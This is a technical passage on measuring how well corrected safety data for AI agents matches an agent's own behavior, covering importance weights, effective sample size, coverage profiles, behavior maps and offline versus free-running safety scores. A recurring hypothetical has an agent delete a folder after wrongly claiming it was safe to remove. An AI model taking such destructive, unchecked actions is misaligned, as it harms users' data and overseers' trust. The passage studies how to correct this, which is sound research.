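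Their method, ReOPD, replays a recorded teacher trajectory up to some turn, lets the student write the next action, and trains the student toward the teacher's probabilities for that action. The environment never runs during training. ReOPD chooses turn t with probability proportional to 0.6ᵗ, which favors early turns, where the two models' histories differ least. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics problems with a Python tool, for a 4-billion-parameter student that started at 45.0%.

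| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | On-policy distillation | ReOPD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9% | 51.0% | 53.7% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.5% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.7% | 51.1% | 52.5% | 1.4 |

On search tasks the two methods scored within 0.1 points of each other. ReOPD can therefore substitute for live rollouts and is at least four times as fast per rollout, but the results only partly support the explanation. Liao and colleagues expect the largest gains where the teacher is furthest ahead of the student, yet in this table the gain shrinks as the teacher's lead grows. They also found that histories from the teacher worked better than histories from stronger models. That could mean that the teacher's guidance is best on histories familiar to it, or that the stronger models' histories were even less relevant to the student.

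Favoring early turns works poorly for safety edits. Step 6 of the disk run would get only 8% of the weight of step 1.

A more direct test is to let the corrector take over from the agent's state and see whether it succeeds. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, define the recoverability gap as the teacher's accuracy from the start minus its accuracy after t tokens of the student's answer:

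Δ(t) = A(x) − A(x | first t student tokens)

On mathematics problems, their teacher solved 65.3% from the start, 62.7% after 100 student tokens and 51.8% after 300, barely above the student's 51.0%. The drop may occur because the student's text misleads the teacher, or because the student has made the problem harder to solve from that point. In the disk run, for example, a corrector that takes over after the deletion can't save the folder, however good its judgment is.

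*State-OPD* separates these causes by holding the environment fixed. It lets a 4-billion-parameter student act in ALFWorld, restores the environment at various turns, and has a 32-billion-parameter teacher continue from there. The teacher sees either the student's full history or the same history without the student's reasoning.

| Turn at which the teacher takes over | Success with the student's reasoning | Success without it | Difference in points (95% interval) |
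|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 14.8% | 15.6% | +0.8 (−4.8 to 6.9) |
| 11–20 | 18.0% | 21.1% | +3.1 (−9.5 to 17.7) |
| 21–30 | 10.2% | 30.5% | +20.3 (5.5 to 37.1) |

Once the student's reasoning was removed, the teacher succeeded most often from the late states, so those states were still recoverable. With a 0.6-billion-parameter student, removing the reasoning raised the teacher's success rate by 12 to 14 points at every depth. At least in this environment, much of the teacher's unreliability came from reading the student's reasoning.

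The teacher's token probabilities are a poorer guide to its reliability. In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's perplexity on the student's text rises from turn to turn, and they took this as a sign that its advice gets worse. But a teacher that correctly recognizes a mistake also assigns it a low probability. In *State-OPD*, the teacher performed worse when it saw the student's reasoning, yet its divergence from the student fell with depth in that condition and rose when the reasoning was hidden.

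The two explanations also suggest different remedies. Li, Zheng and colleagues let the teacher take some of the turns, as in DAgger, to keep the student's runs in familiar states. This raised success rates by an average of 25.5% relative to plain distillation across three environments and three student sizes. *State-OPD* reran the method with a different teacher, which raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average success from 18.9% to 20.4% but lowered a 4-billion-parameter student's from 26.1% to 25.2%. Hiding the student's earlier reasoning from the teacher, with no other change, raised the larger student's success in ALFWorld from 32.4% to 41.7%. Each of these reruns used a single training seed.

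A developer of corrected data can use the same technique without losing coverage. The corrector sees only the task, the commands and their results, while the training example keeps the agent's full history. If the agent wrote at step 5 that the export folder was left over from an old migration and safe to remove, the corrector doesn't see that claim and has to judge the folder from the evidence. However, the correction may not address the agent's mistaken reasoning, and the agent may then assign the safe action a lower probability.

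## Importance weights and the divergence between trajectory distributions

An importance weight is the ratio of a whole trajectory's probabilities under two policies. It accounts for both actions and histories without needing an embedding, whereas likelihood scores actions on the histories in the corrected data, and coverage uses an embedding to compare histories. With text, however, whole-trajectory weights usually become useless within a few hundred tokens, and it can be hard to tell whether the cause is the distance between the policies or just the trajectory's length.

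### From weights to an effective sample size

Let P again be the agent's distribution over trajectories and Q the corrector's, with policies π and μ. The weight of a trajectory τ drawn from Q is

w(τ) = P(τ) / Q(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

The task and environment terms are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the importance weight. A weight of 3 means that the agent produces the trajectory three times as often as the corrector. As long as the corrector can produce every trajectory that the agent can, weighted averages over the corrector's data reproduce averages over the agent's behavior, and the weights average 1.

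The effective sample size (ESS) shows how evenly n weights are spread:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is n when all n weights are equal, and it approaches 1 as a single weight dominates. For four trajectories with weights 10, 1, 1 and 1, it is 169 / 103, or about 1.6.

In a large sample, the ratio ESS / n approaches 1 / E[w²], where the average is over Q. This links it to the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the weights:

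χ²(P ‖ Q) = E over τ from Q of (w(τ) − 1)² = E[w²] − 1

ESS / n ≈ 1 / (1 + χ²(P ‖ Q))

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the weight, while the chi-squared divergence averages the square of the weight, so a few large weights influence the chi-squared divergence far more. Because KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ log(1 + χ²(P ‖ Q)), the effective sample size is at most exp(−KL(P ‖ Q)) times the actual sample size.

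At step 6 of the disk run, the agent checks the folder with probability 0.02 and the corrector with probability 0.95. A run with a check gets the weight 0.02 / 0.95 = 0.021, and a run with a deletion gets 0.98 / 0.05 = 19.6. The average squared weight is 19.2, so this one decision reduces the effective sample size to 5.2% of the number of runs. This is just under the upper limit of 5.8% implied by the KL divergence of 2.84 nats.

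Now suppose that the corrector always checks, as a safety corrector should. Every record then has the weight 0.02, the weights are perfectly equal, and the formula returns an effective sample size of 100%. Yet the agent deletes the folder in 98% of its runs and no record shows a deletion, so the true divergence is infinite. The formula misses this because it divides out the scale of the weights. Their mean does reveal it, since it is 0.02 instead of 1. A developer should therefore report the mean weight next to the effective sample size. (In small samples, a low mean can also arise because the rare large weights haven't turned up yet.)

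The developer can avoid this problem by weighting in the other direction, drawing rollouts from the agent and weighting them toward the corrector. The 2% of runs with a check then get a weight of 50 and the others get zero, so the effective sample size is 2% of the rollouts, equal to the share that shows the corrected behavior.

### What length does to the weights

Suppose the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities is independent from token to token and normally distributed with a variance of 0.01. A typical token then differs in probability by about 10%. Over T tokens, log w has variance σ² = 0.01T. Its mean must be −σ²/2, because the weights average 1. For a normal distribution this gives E[w²] = exp(σ²), so

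ESS / n = exp(−0.01T)

| Tokens | KL divergence, in nats | Share of the sample left | Out of 1,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2 | 67% | 670 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 37% | 368 |
| 400 | 2 | 1.8% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

The per-token divergence is 0.005 nats in every row. In the full rewrite of the disk run, the corrector's wording added about 0.5 nats per token. If all of that were divergence, each token would divide the effective sample size by about 2.7.

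The last row also shows a measurement problem, which is that the formula can't return less than 1. A developer with 1,000 such trajectories would compute an effective sample size of perhaps a handful, not 0.05. Any two sets of long trajectories are likely to have values near this minimum, and the measure then can't be used to tell which set is further from the agent's own behavior.

Real ratios have heavier tails than the normal distribution. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with samples from an increasingly outdated copy of itself. The effective sample size of the per-token ratios fell below one half at step 11, when the mean log-ratio was −0.15 nats. Under a normal distribution, this would happen at −0.35 nats, which the run reached three steps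 later. In a smaller model, the ratios for most tokens stayed near 1 and the change was concentrated in a few tokens. Edited data should show the same pattern, because the corrector makes large changes to a few decisions.

A clinical example shows that a collapsed sample size may reveal little. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared several treatment policies with the records of 500 intensive-care patients in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure medication. The researchers limited each step's ratio to between 1/20 and 20 and counted how often the limits applied.

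| Policy | Effective trajectories out of 500 | Steps where the cap applied |
|---|---|---|
| Small network fitted to the clinicians' logged actions | 2.46 | 0.2% |
| 4-billion-parameter language model, not fine-tuned | 2.1 | 88.9% |
| Always the action with the highest estimated value | 1.09 | 91.8% |
| Uniformly random | 1.0 | 0.8% |

The language model's probabilities differed from the clinicians' by more than a factor of 20 at almost 90% of steps, and its largest weight made up 63% of the total. The fitted network's probabilities almost never differed that much. Yet both were left with about two trajectories out of 500, even though the patients averaged fewer than ten decisions each. Pei and colleagues conclude that small departures compound over a patient's stay.

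This explanation is probably right, but the departures were not tiny. If the log-ratios were normal, an effective sample size of 2.46 out of 500 would require the two probabilities to differ by a factor of about two at a typical decision. Part of that gap is artificial, because the fitted network ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes its most probable actions more likely than in the reference. The clinicians' true probabilities are also unknown, so a second fitted network with a minimum probability of 0.0001 stands in for them. The share of capped steps separates the language model from the fitted network much better than the effective sample size does, but it fails to detect the random policy, whose probabilities are seldom off by as much as a factor of 20.

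The effective sample size is more useful for following one model over time, with trajectories of similar length. In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with samples from a version ten updates old. The effective sample size of the whole-answer weights declined and then collapsed before the KL divergence between the two versions spiked and accuracy dropped. They saw the same order in a smaller model and on other tasks. They also found that ESS / n could be below 1 even in ordinary on-policy training, so they divide the ratio by its on-policy value.

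A developer of corrected data can compute the effective sample size on fresh rollouts to get a baseline for zero distance. Computing it after each step, rather than only at the end, shows whether it drops at the edit or declines steadily because of the wording.

### Weights over tokens, steps and trajectories

Multiplying fewer ratios slows the collapse, but the product describes less of the difference between the policies. Suppose the corrector in the disk example checks the folder in 95% of runs and otherwise writes almost exactly like the agent, with the same variance of 0.01 per token as above. The run has ten steps of 40 tokens, and one token in step 6 determines whether the folder survives.

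| Ratio taken over | Weight of a typical run with a check | Share of the sample left | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deciding token | 0.021 | 5.2% | The rest of the action, the route to it and everything after |
| Step 6 | 0.017 | 3.5% | The route to step 6 and everything after |
| Steps 1 to 6 | 0.006 | 0.5% | Everything after step 6 |
| The whole run | 0.003 | 0.1% | Nothing |
| The whole run, averaged per token | 0.985 | Over 99.9% | That the probabilities multiply |

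The average in the last row is the geometric mean of the token ratios, w^(1/T). Huang and colleagues describe GSPO, a training method that defines its ratios this way and makes reinforcement learning more stable for mixture-of-experts models. As a measure of distance, the geometric mean has the same weakness as mean surprisal, because one decisive choice barely changes an average over 400 tokens.

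Li, Zhou and Lan analyze a training method that uses another policy's samples without weighting the tokens, and they split its bias into parts. One part comes from the histories, which the other policy visits with different frequencies. Another comes from the continuations, because the value of an action depends on which policy acts afterward. A third comes from the token itself. Weighting each token by its ratio would remove this third part but not the first two. In corrected data, the histories are often the larger problem. The per-step ratios can all be close to 1 after the folder check, even though the agent gets there in one run out of fifty.

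Very uneven whole-trajectory weights may have no practical effect. In one experiment, Li, Zhou and Lan sampled from a low-precision copy of the model being trained. The log-ratios added up to 8.9 nats on long answers, a factor of about 7,000. The remaining bias in the training updates was still no larger than their random noise. Rounding errors had changed the probabilities without favoring good or bad answers.

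For corrected data, it is reasonable to report the per-step weight at the edited steps, which shows how unusual each correction is for the agent, and the cumulative weight up to each edit, which shows how rarely the agent gets into a position to make that correction.

### When nobody knows the corrector's probabilities

Computing an importance weight requires the corrector's probability of the action, μ(a | s), as well as the agent's, π(a | s). As with the KL divergence, the developer can get the corrector's probabilities from an open model, but not from a person or a closed model. If the corrector is a program that always replaces a deletion with a listing, the listing has probability 1, so the weight equals the agent's own probability of the edit and provides no more information than surprisal.

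An open model has to score its corrections under the prompt it had when it wrote them. The resulting probability is still wrong if the model generated hidden reasoning first, because the probability of the visible text is a sum over all the reasoning that could have produced it. Filtering also changes the distribution. If a fifth of the corrector's attempts pass a safety check, the probability of each surviving correction in the dataset is five times what the model assigned.

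Even full access may not give accurate weights. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) reweighted responses by Llama 3.3 70B to 4,961 user prompts toward other policies. One of these policies was the same model with the same system prompt and a different random seed. Its effective sample size was 26%, when it should have been close to 100%. They suspect tokenization mismatches, randomness in the provider's interface, or a difference between the probabilities used for sampling and for scoring. The same errors could reduce an edited dataset's effective size by three quarters before any edit has an effect.

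Without access to the corrector's probabilities, the kind of classifier described for state coverage can estimate the ratio directly. For whole trajectories, with c(τ) as the estimated probability that τ came from the agent, it gives

w(τ) ≈ c(τ) / (1 − c(τ))

The estimate is least accurate where the distance is greatest. Changing c from 0.999 to 0.9999 multiplies the weight by ten, and a few hundred examples are too few to distinguish these values. If the corrector has one recognizable habit, the classifier may separate the two sets perfectly, and the ratios then depend mostly on when training stopped. An underconfident classifier errs in the opposite direction by keeping c away from 0 and 1, which makes the weights appear too even and the effective sample size too large. Classifying a short summary of each run, such as its sequence of commands, reduces these errors but leaves out the wording.

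Another option is to fit a model of the corrector, as Pei and colleagues did for the clinicians. For text, this could be a copy of the agent fine-tuned on half of the corrected data and scored on the other half. This approach risks being circular. In the clinical study by Pei and colleagues, the fitted clinician model has an effective sample size of 500 out of 500 when compared with itself, and they point out that this doesn't validate the model.

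None of these methods helps with an edit that the agent would almost never write. Suppose a safety engineer inserts a command with an unusual combination of options, and the agent assigns it a probability of 10⁻¹². The weight is then near zero whatever probability the corrector assigned. If every record is like this, normalizing the weights only picks out the least implausible record and makes it look representative. The inverse ratio, μ / π, is enormous, so one such edit dominates the average. A single-step edit that keeps the observation produced by the deleted action has no valid weight, because the environment terms no longer cancel.

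### Other ways to read the weights

A developer who has weights can compute several further statistics from them at almost no cost.

The **largest-weight share** is max(w) / Σw. It is easy to explain and identifies a specific trajectory that someone can read. In the clinical study, one patient accounted for 63% of the evidence about the language model.

The **tail index** describes how quickly very large weights become rare. If the chance that a weight exceeds u falls in proportion to u^(−α), then α is the index. Hill's estimator computes it from the k largest weights:

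α ≈ k / Σᵢ log( w₍ᵢ₎ / w₍ₖ₊₁₎ )

where w₍₁₎ is the largest weight, w₍₂₎ the next, and the sum runs over the top k. Below 2, the variance of the weights is infinite, so the effective share of the sample keeps falling as the data grows. Below 1, even the mean is infinite.

**Overlap** is a coarser comparison of the two distributions. The Bhattacharyya affinity sums √(p · q) over the possible outcomes. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no outcomes in common. Landesberg and Narayan compute it on the scores that a judge model gives the responses, so it ignores differences in wording. They regard values below 0.5 as a severe mismatch. For the decision at step 6, the affinity is √(0.02 × 0.95) + √(0.98 × 0.05) = 0.36.

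They also define **target-typicality coverage**, which is convenient for edited data because it doesn't need the corrector's probabilities. It takes the mean surprisal per token of each of the target policy's own responses and finds the value that 90% of them fall below. The coverage is the share of the recorded data that also falls below that value. In the disk example, suppose 90% of the agent's own rollouts have a mean surprisal under 0.5 nats. The single-step edit at 0.61 and the full rewrite at 1.01 would then both count as atypical. The measure has the same faults as mean surprisal, so a short edit in a long run would still count as typical.

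In the experiment with Llama 3.3, Landesberg and Narayan computed the raw weights, then smoothed them by making each weight depend on the judge's score and rescaling the mean to 1.

| Target policy | ESS, raw weights | ESS, smoothed | Tail index, raw | Target-typicality coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 1.08 | 79.6% |
| Same model, different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 0.56 | 49.4% |
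| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.7% | 82.1% | 0.32 | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful model | 0.4% | 84.6% | 0.13 | 25.6% |

Smoothing raised every effective sample size above 80%, even though the recorded responses still contained little of what the other policies typically write. The weighted estimates then ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing, while scoring fresh responses from each policy ranked 94% correctly.

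Target-typicality coverage did detect the problem. Landesberg and Narayan recommend not relying on recorded data when coverage is below 70%, but they chose this threshold for about 5,000 prompts and small differences in quality, so it may not suit a set of 200 agent runs. Three of the tail indices are below 1, which would mean an infinite average weight, but true importance weights can't average more than 1. Either the scored probabilities were wrong or the sample was too small to show the real tail.

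Landesberg and Narayan also explain the failure with a lower limit on the standard error (SE) of any weighted estimate. Take a region of trajectories that the target policy produces with probability α and the data contains with probability β. Then

SE ≥ σ · (α / √(βn)) · √(1 + χ²)

where σ is the smallest noise in the outcome within the region, and χ² compares the two distributions inside it. For the deletions in the disk example, α is 0.98 and β is 0.05, so the limit is at least 4.4σ / √n. A developer would need about 19 times as many corrected runs as fresh rollouts to estimate how the agent behaves after a deletion. The limit holds however cleverly someone smooths the weights.

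### The coverage profile

Both the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence reduce the weights to an average. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, look instead at how often the ratio is too large. For a data source μ and a model π, they define the coverage profile at level N as

Cov_N(μ ‖ π) = probability, for y drawn from μ, that μ(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ N

Despite the name, it measures missing coverage, so lower is better. If a response is N times rarer under the model than in the data, the model needs roughly N times as many attempts to produce it. A low value at level N therefore means the model can reproduce most of what the data source does within about N attempts.

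The next table compares two invented sets of corrections. In set A, every correction is 6 nats less likely under the agent than under the corrector. In set B, 90% of the corrections are 1 nat less likely and the other 10% are 51 nats less likely.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-ratio (KL divergence) | 6 nats | 6 nats |
| Coverage profile at N = 100 | 100% | 10% |
| Coverage profile at N = 1,000 | 0% | 10% |

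The average loss doesn't distinguish these sets. With 100 attempts per task, set B is much more accessible to the agent, because most of its corrections need only a few tries. With several thousand, set A is more accessible, because the agent never produces a tenth of the corrections in set B.

Chen and colleagues prove that a low coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed, where a model makes N attempts and a checker selects the best. They also trained models on a graph-reasoning task and recorded the KL divergence, the coverage profile and the chance of at least one success in N attempts. The KL divergence kept improving during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted success about equally well at small N, but the coverage profile was the better predictor at large N. The KL divergence also grew with answer length, whereas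 the coverage profile at the end of training did not.

The KL divergence can mislead because it is an average, and one rare outcome can dominate it. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 0.1% in the data source but is absent from the training set. A model that copies the training frequencies gives it zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite. The coverage profile is only 0.1%, because the model covers every other outcome. Similarly, one bizarre command in a thousand hand-made corrections can dominate the average, but it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the coverage profile.

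The corrector's probabilities μ are unknown, which is a problem here too. But because μ can't exceed 1, the share of corrections with π(a | s) ≤ 1/N is an upper limit on the coverage profile, and it is exact for a program that always makes the same edit. To choose among several checkpoints, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing each one with every other and counting the held-out examples to which the other gives at least N times the probability. They then select the checkpoint whose largest count is smallest. In their experiment, this method picked better models for repeated sampling than choosing the lowest KL divergence did.

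For agents, the profile is more informative for decisions than for exact wording. The single-step edit of the disk run was about 84 nats more surprising than the agent's own text, mostly because of its phrasing, so no realistic N would cover it. The decision to check has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.02, or about 48, so fifty is a reasonable number of attempts to allow for the agent to check unprompted, which matters if reinforcement learning is to reward checking. Chen and colleagues define a similar profile for the final answers to reasoning problems and prove that it is never larger than the profile for full text.

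The theory is less informative about fine-tuning on corrections. It links coverage to success when a model samples repeatedly and something selects the successes, but an agent in deployment usually gets one attempt and can't undo some mistakes, such as deleting a folder.

### Agent Behavior Maps

If two policies are close, the variance of their log-ratio can stand in for the divergence between their trajectories. Fujikawa and colleagues build on this to compare agents without running them:

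1. Collect a fixed set of reference trajectories from any source.
2. Have each agent score every recorded action, given the history before it.
3. Subtract the agent's own average log-probability from its scores. The resulting list of numbers gives the agent's position on the map.
4. Measure the distance D between the positions of two agents, where D² is the variance over all recorded steps of the log-ratio between them.

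The estimated trajectory divergence is (T̄ / 2) · D², where T̄ is the average number of steps. This has the same form as the normal example above, in which 400 tokens with a variance of 0.01 gave a divergence of 2 nats. Subtracting the average removes any constant difference in confidence, so a corrector's prose would not add to the distance just by making every action slightly less likely.

Fujikawa and colleagues prove a limit on the error. Let K be the true KL divergence. With probability at least 1 − δ,

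| K − (T̄ / 2) · D² | ≤ T_max · ε² · (ε/4 + λ/2 + 3u) + m² / (2T̄)

T_max is the maximum number of steps, and ε is the largest log-ratio between the agents for any action. λ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between each agent's trajectory distribution and the reference distribution. The term u = √(log(8/δ) / (2N)) accounts for the sampling error from using N reference trajectories, and m is the average total log-ratio, which the subtraction removes.

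The limit is informative only for nearly identical agents. With ten steps, 500 reference trajectories, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and m = 0, the limit is 0.03 nats, while the divergence itself can't exceed 0.05 nats. If training raises the chance of a folder check from 2% to 90%, ε is at least 3.8 and the limit grows to about 175 nats, which is too large to guarantee anything.

The experiments are more encouraging. Eight models each solved the same 988 household tasks in ALFWorld, and every model scored every run, so the divergence could be measured directly for all 28 pairs. The map's distances had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the measured values, but overestimated them by a median factor of 7.5. An alternative that adds up the log-ratios over each trajectory before taking the variance ranked the pairs almost as well, at 0.94, but overestimated the divergence by a factor of 74. The map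 can therefore show which of two agents is closer to a third, but not how many nats away it is.

The correlation of 0.95 probably overstates somewhat how well the method works, because the 28 pairs come from only eight models and the reference trajectories were the same models' own runs. With reference trajectories from two other sources, the correlation was 0.88. Corrected data is an even less favorable reference if no agent in the comparison would visit its histories, because the map can't detect differences in situations that the reference trajectories don't contain.

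Fujikawa and colleagues placed 100 open models on a map built from 500 ALFWorld trajectories. They predicted each model's success rate from those of its nearest neighbors, without using its own runs.

| Environment | Neighbors on the map | Number of parameters | Mean log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| TextWorld, text adventures | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| BFCL, function calls | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
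| MiniWoB++, web pages | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.22 |

The figures are correlations between predicted and measured success. In ALFWorld, the mean log-likelihood of the reference actions barely predicted success, but the pattern of likelihoods a model assigned to actions across situations predicted it well. Models close together on the map also took more similar sequences of actions than models matched by success rate. The advantage was smaller in other environments, and on web pages the number of parameters was a much better predictor.

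For corrected data, this suggests comparing the pattern of log-probabilities across steps instead of their average. A developer could score the corrected tool calls under the original agent, several trained checkpoints and other agents whose safety in free-running use is known, then see which agents each checkpoint resembles. The method needs log-probabilities from every agent compared, which excludes many commercial models. Fujikawa and colleagues predicted task success across existing models, but a change in safety within one model after training may be harder to predict.

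## Safety scores on given histories and in free-running use

Likelihood, coverage and importance weights describe the training data but don't show whether an agent trained on it acts safely. A developer can test this by scoring the trained agent twice with the same judge, first on histories from held-out corrected data and then in free-running use. The gap between the two scores measures transfer more directly than the other measures do, but the developer can compute it only after training. Comparing five datasets therefore requires training five agents, although short training runs may be enough to rule out the worst datasets.

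### Given histories, replayed starts and free runs

Before training, the developer sets aside some tasks together with their corrected trajectories. The trained agent then faces these tasks under three conditions:

1. The agent reads a recorded history and writes the next step. A judge (a person, program or model) labels the step safe or unsafe. The developer discards the step and moves on to the next recorded history.
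2. The agent starts the same task in a fresh sandbox and works to the end. The judge labels each step in the same way.
3. The developer executes the first k recorded actions in a fresh sandbox, then releases the agent to finish the task.

The prompt, sampling temperature, turn limit and judge must stay the same across conditions. The judge is the easiest to change by mistake, because many offline scores count a step as correct only if it matches the recorded action, while online scores depend on what happened in the environment.

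Replaying works with regenerated endings. It fails after a single-step edit, because the sandbox returns results that the record doesn't contain.

In the disk run, releasing the agent after step 5 tests whether it decides to check the folder, and releasing it after step 6 tests whether it knows what to do with the result. If the agent is safe in both cases but often unsafe when it runs from the start, the cause is probably the situations it gets itself into, such as finding the database directory instead of the export folder.

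### Separating the arithmetic from the states

Suppose the trained agent acts safely on 98% of the given histories. If every step of a ten-step task carried the same independent risk, the agent would complete the task safely with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Suppose that in free-running use it completes only 60% of these tasks safely. Its average safety rate per step in the states it reaches itself is then 0.60^(1/10), or about 95%.

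| | Safe per step | All ten steps safe | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unsafe steps | 100% | 100% | – |
| Predicted from given histories | 98% | 82% | 18 points, from arithmetic |
| Measured in free-running use | 95% | 60% | 22 more points, from the states |

The agent would lose the 18 points even if its own histories matched the recorded ones, so only a lower error rate on familiar histories can recover them, not better coverage. It loses the other 22 points because it acts less safely in its own states.

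Replayed starts show how the second loss builds up. The measured values below are invented but plausible.

| Steps replayed | Steps left | Predicted at 98% per step | Measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 82% | 60% | 22 points |
| 3 | 7 | 87% | 72% | 15 points |
| 6 | 4 | 92% | 87% | 5 points |
| 9 | 1 | 98% | 98% | 0 points |

With one step left, the agent acts on a recorded history, so the setup guarantees that the gap disappears. A gap that grows smoothly with the number of free steps suggests gradual drift, while a sudden change between two values of k suggests that a particular step is responsible.

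The prediction assumes that steps are independent and equally risky, which is rarely true. Suppose all the failures on given histories come from a tenth of the tasks, in which the agent is unsafe at 20% of steps. The average is still 98%, but the agent would complete 91% of tasks safely, including all of the easy ones and 11% of the hard ones. The loss from the states is then 31 points, not 22. Differences between tasks always raise the expected completion rate above the simple formula's prediction, so the formula tends to understate the effect of the states. Differences between steps lower the expected rate, but usually by less. With nine harmless steps and one that the agent gets right 80% of the time, the average is again 98% and the true product is 80%. Multiplying the rates step by step within each task and then averaging over tasks is safer, but it takes several samples per history.

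The free-running score needs no such assumption. Let hₜ be the share of runs that become unsafe at step t, out of those that were safe until then. The share of runs that stay safe throughout is exactly

F = ∏ₜ (1 − hₜ)

Plotting hₜ and the failure rate on given histories at each step shows where the two begin to differ, much as plotting embedding distances by turn shows where the states diverge.

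Sampling error affects both the predicted and the measured scores. With 2,000 given steps, the 98% score has a standard error of about 0.3 points, or more if steps from the same record resemble each other. Raising the score to the tenth power multiplies that error by about eight, so the predicted 82% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. With 200 free runs, the measured 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

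### Correcting given mistakes and one's own

An older experiment shows that the two scores can move in opposite directions. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, studied self-correction, in which a model answers a problem and then may revise its answer. They paired wrong answers that Gemini 1.5 Flash gave to mathematics problems with correct ones, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. Like corrected agent data, these pairs teach a model to repair mistakes that an earlier version of it made.

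During training, researchers measured how often the model corrected a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, and how often it corrected first attempts it had just written itself. The correction rate rose on the fixed attempts, though only slightly on held-out problems. It fell substantially on the model's own attempts, which a developer tracking only the fixed set would have missed.

A second experiment, on programming with Gemini 1.0 Pro, shows that the score on given mistakes can provide very little information. In the columns for the model's own programs, the figures are shares of all problems.

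| Training | Repairs of another model's wrong programs | Own wrong programs fixed | Own correct programs broken | Net gain from second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 7.9% | 4.9% | +3.0 points |
| Fine-tuning on pairs | 59.8% | 4.3% | 6.1% | −1.8 points |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% | +12.2 points |

SCoRe trains a model by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. The two trained models repair given programs almost equally well, but their scores for improving their own programs differ by 14 points. The benchmark for the model's own programs has only 164 problems, so the loss of 1.8 points amounts to three problems, while the 14-point difference amounts to about 23.

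Unfamiliar states may be only part of the explanation. The given programs were all wrong, but the model's own first attempt might be right, so when revising its own work the model also had to decide whether to change anything. Corrected safety data differs from real use in the same way if every record contains a danger and most real tasks contain none.

Kumar and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on corrections often left the first answer unchanged, and that on-policy data did not fix this. When the researchers added pairs in which both answers were right, the model trained on pairs stopped correcting altogether and scored 55.0% on both attempts. Standard reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts also made it less likely to change its answers, which is why SCoRe needs the bonus and a separate first training stage. An agent trained on many safe runs and a few corrections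 could similarly learn to continue whatever it was doing.

### The dispute over exposure bias

Researchers in text generation call the same gap exposure bias, and they have long argued about how much worse a language model does when it continues its own text instead of human-written text.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, provide a measure. Let μ be an expert and π the model. The regret over l tokens adds up the model's errors on its own histories:

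R(l) = Σₜ E over h from π, y from μ of [ log μ(y | h) − log π(y | h) ]

Let ε(l) be the average error per token when the expert supplies the histories. The excess accumulated error is

excess = (R(l) − l · ε(l)) / (l · ε(l)) × 100%

The term l · ε(l) is the error that would accumulate if the model's own histories were no harder than the expert's, so it corresponds to the arithmetic loss, and the excess corresponds to the loss from the states. In the ten-step example, comparing −log 0.60 with −log 0.82 gives an excess of about 150%.

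Arora and colleagues let a small GPT-2 model continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages up to 512 tokens, and used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia as the expert. The accumulated error grew faster than linearly with length, as the theory of compounding errors predicts. The error also depended on how the model picked its tokens.

| Method of picking tokens | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
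|---|---|---|
| Beam search, which keeps the five best continuations | 70% | 0.81 |
| Greedy, always the most probable token | 61% | 0.90 |
| Sampling from the top 94% of probability | 49% | 0.22 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |

The error on expert histories is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the histories each method produces. A free-running test with greedy decoding may therefore not show how an agent behaves when it samples in deployment.

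The experiment also shows why a low held-out loss is poor evidence of good behavior in use. Log perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with the error per token on expert histories, but at only 0.40 with the regret per token. The first correlation is high almost by definition, because held-out loss equals that error plus a constant.

The largest measured excess was 70%, far below the quadratic worst case of 51,100% for 512 tokens. The expert is another small model, so its evaluation of a repetitive or garbled history may be unreliable.

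He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They gave a model trained on Wikipedia either real text or its own text as a history, let it write 20 more words, and compared the quality of the continuations. If errors accumulate, the model should write better after real text, and this advantage should grow as the history gets longer. Real text improved automatic scores by about 1% at most. Human raters preferred the continuations of real text by about 1% for quality and 3% to 4% for consistency with the history. None of these differences clearly grew as the history lengthened from 20 to 60 words.

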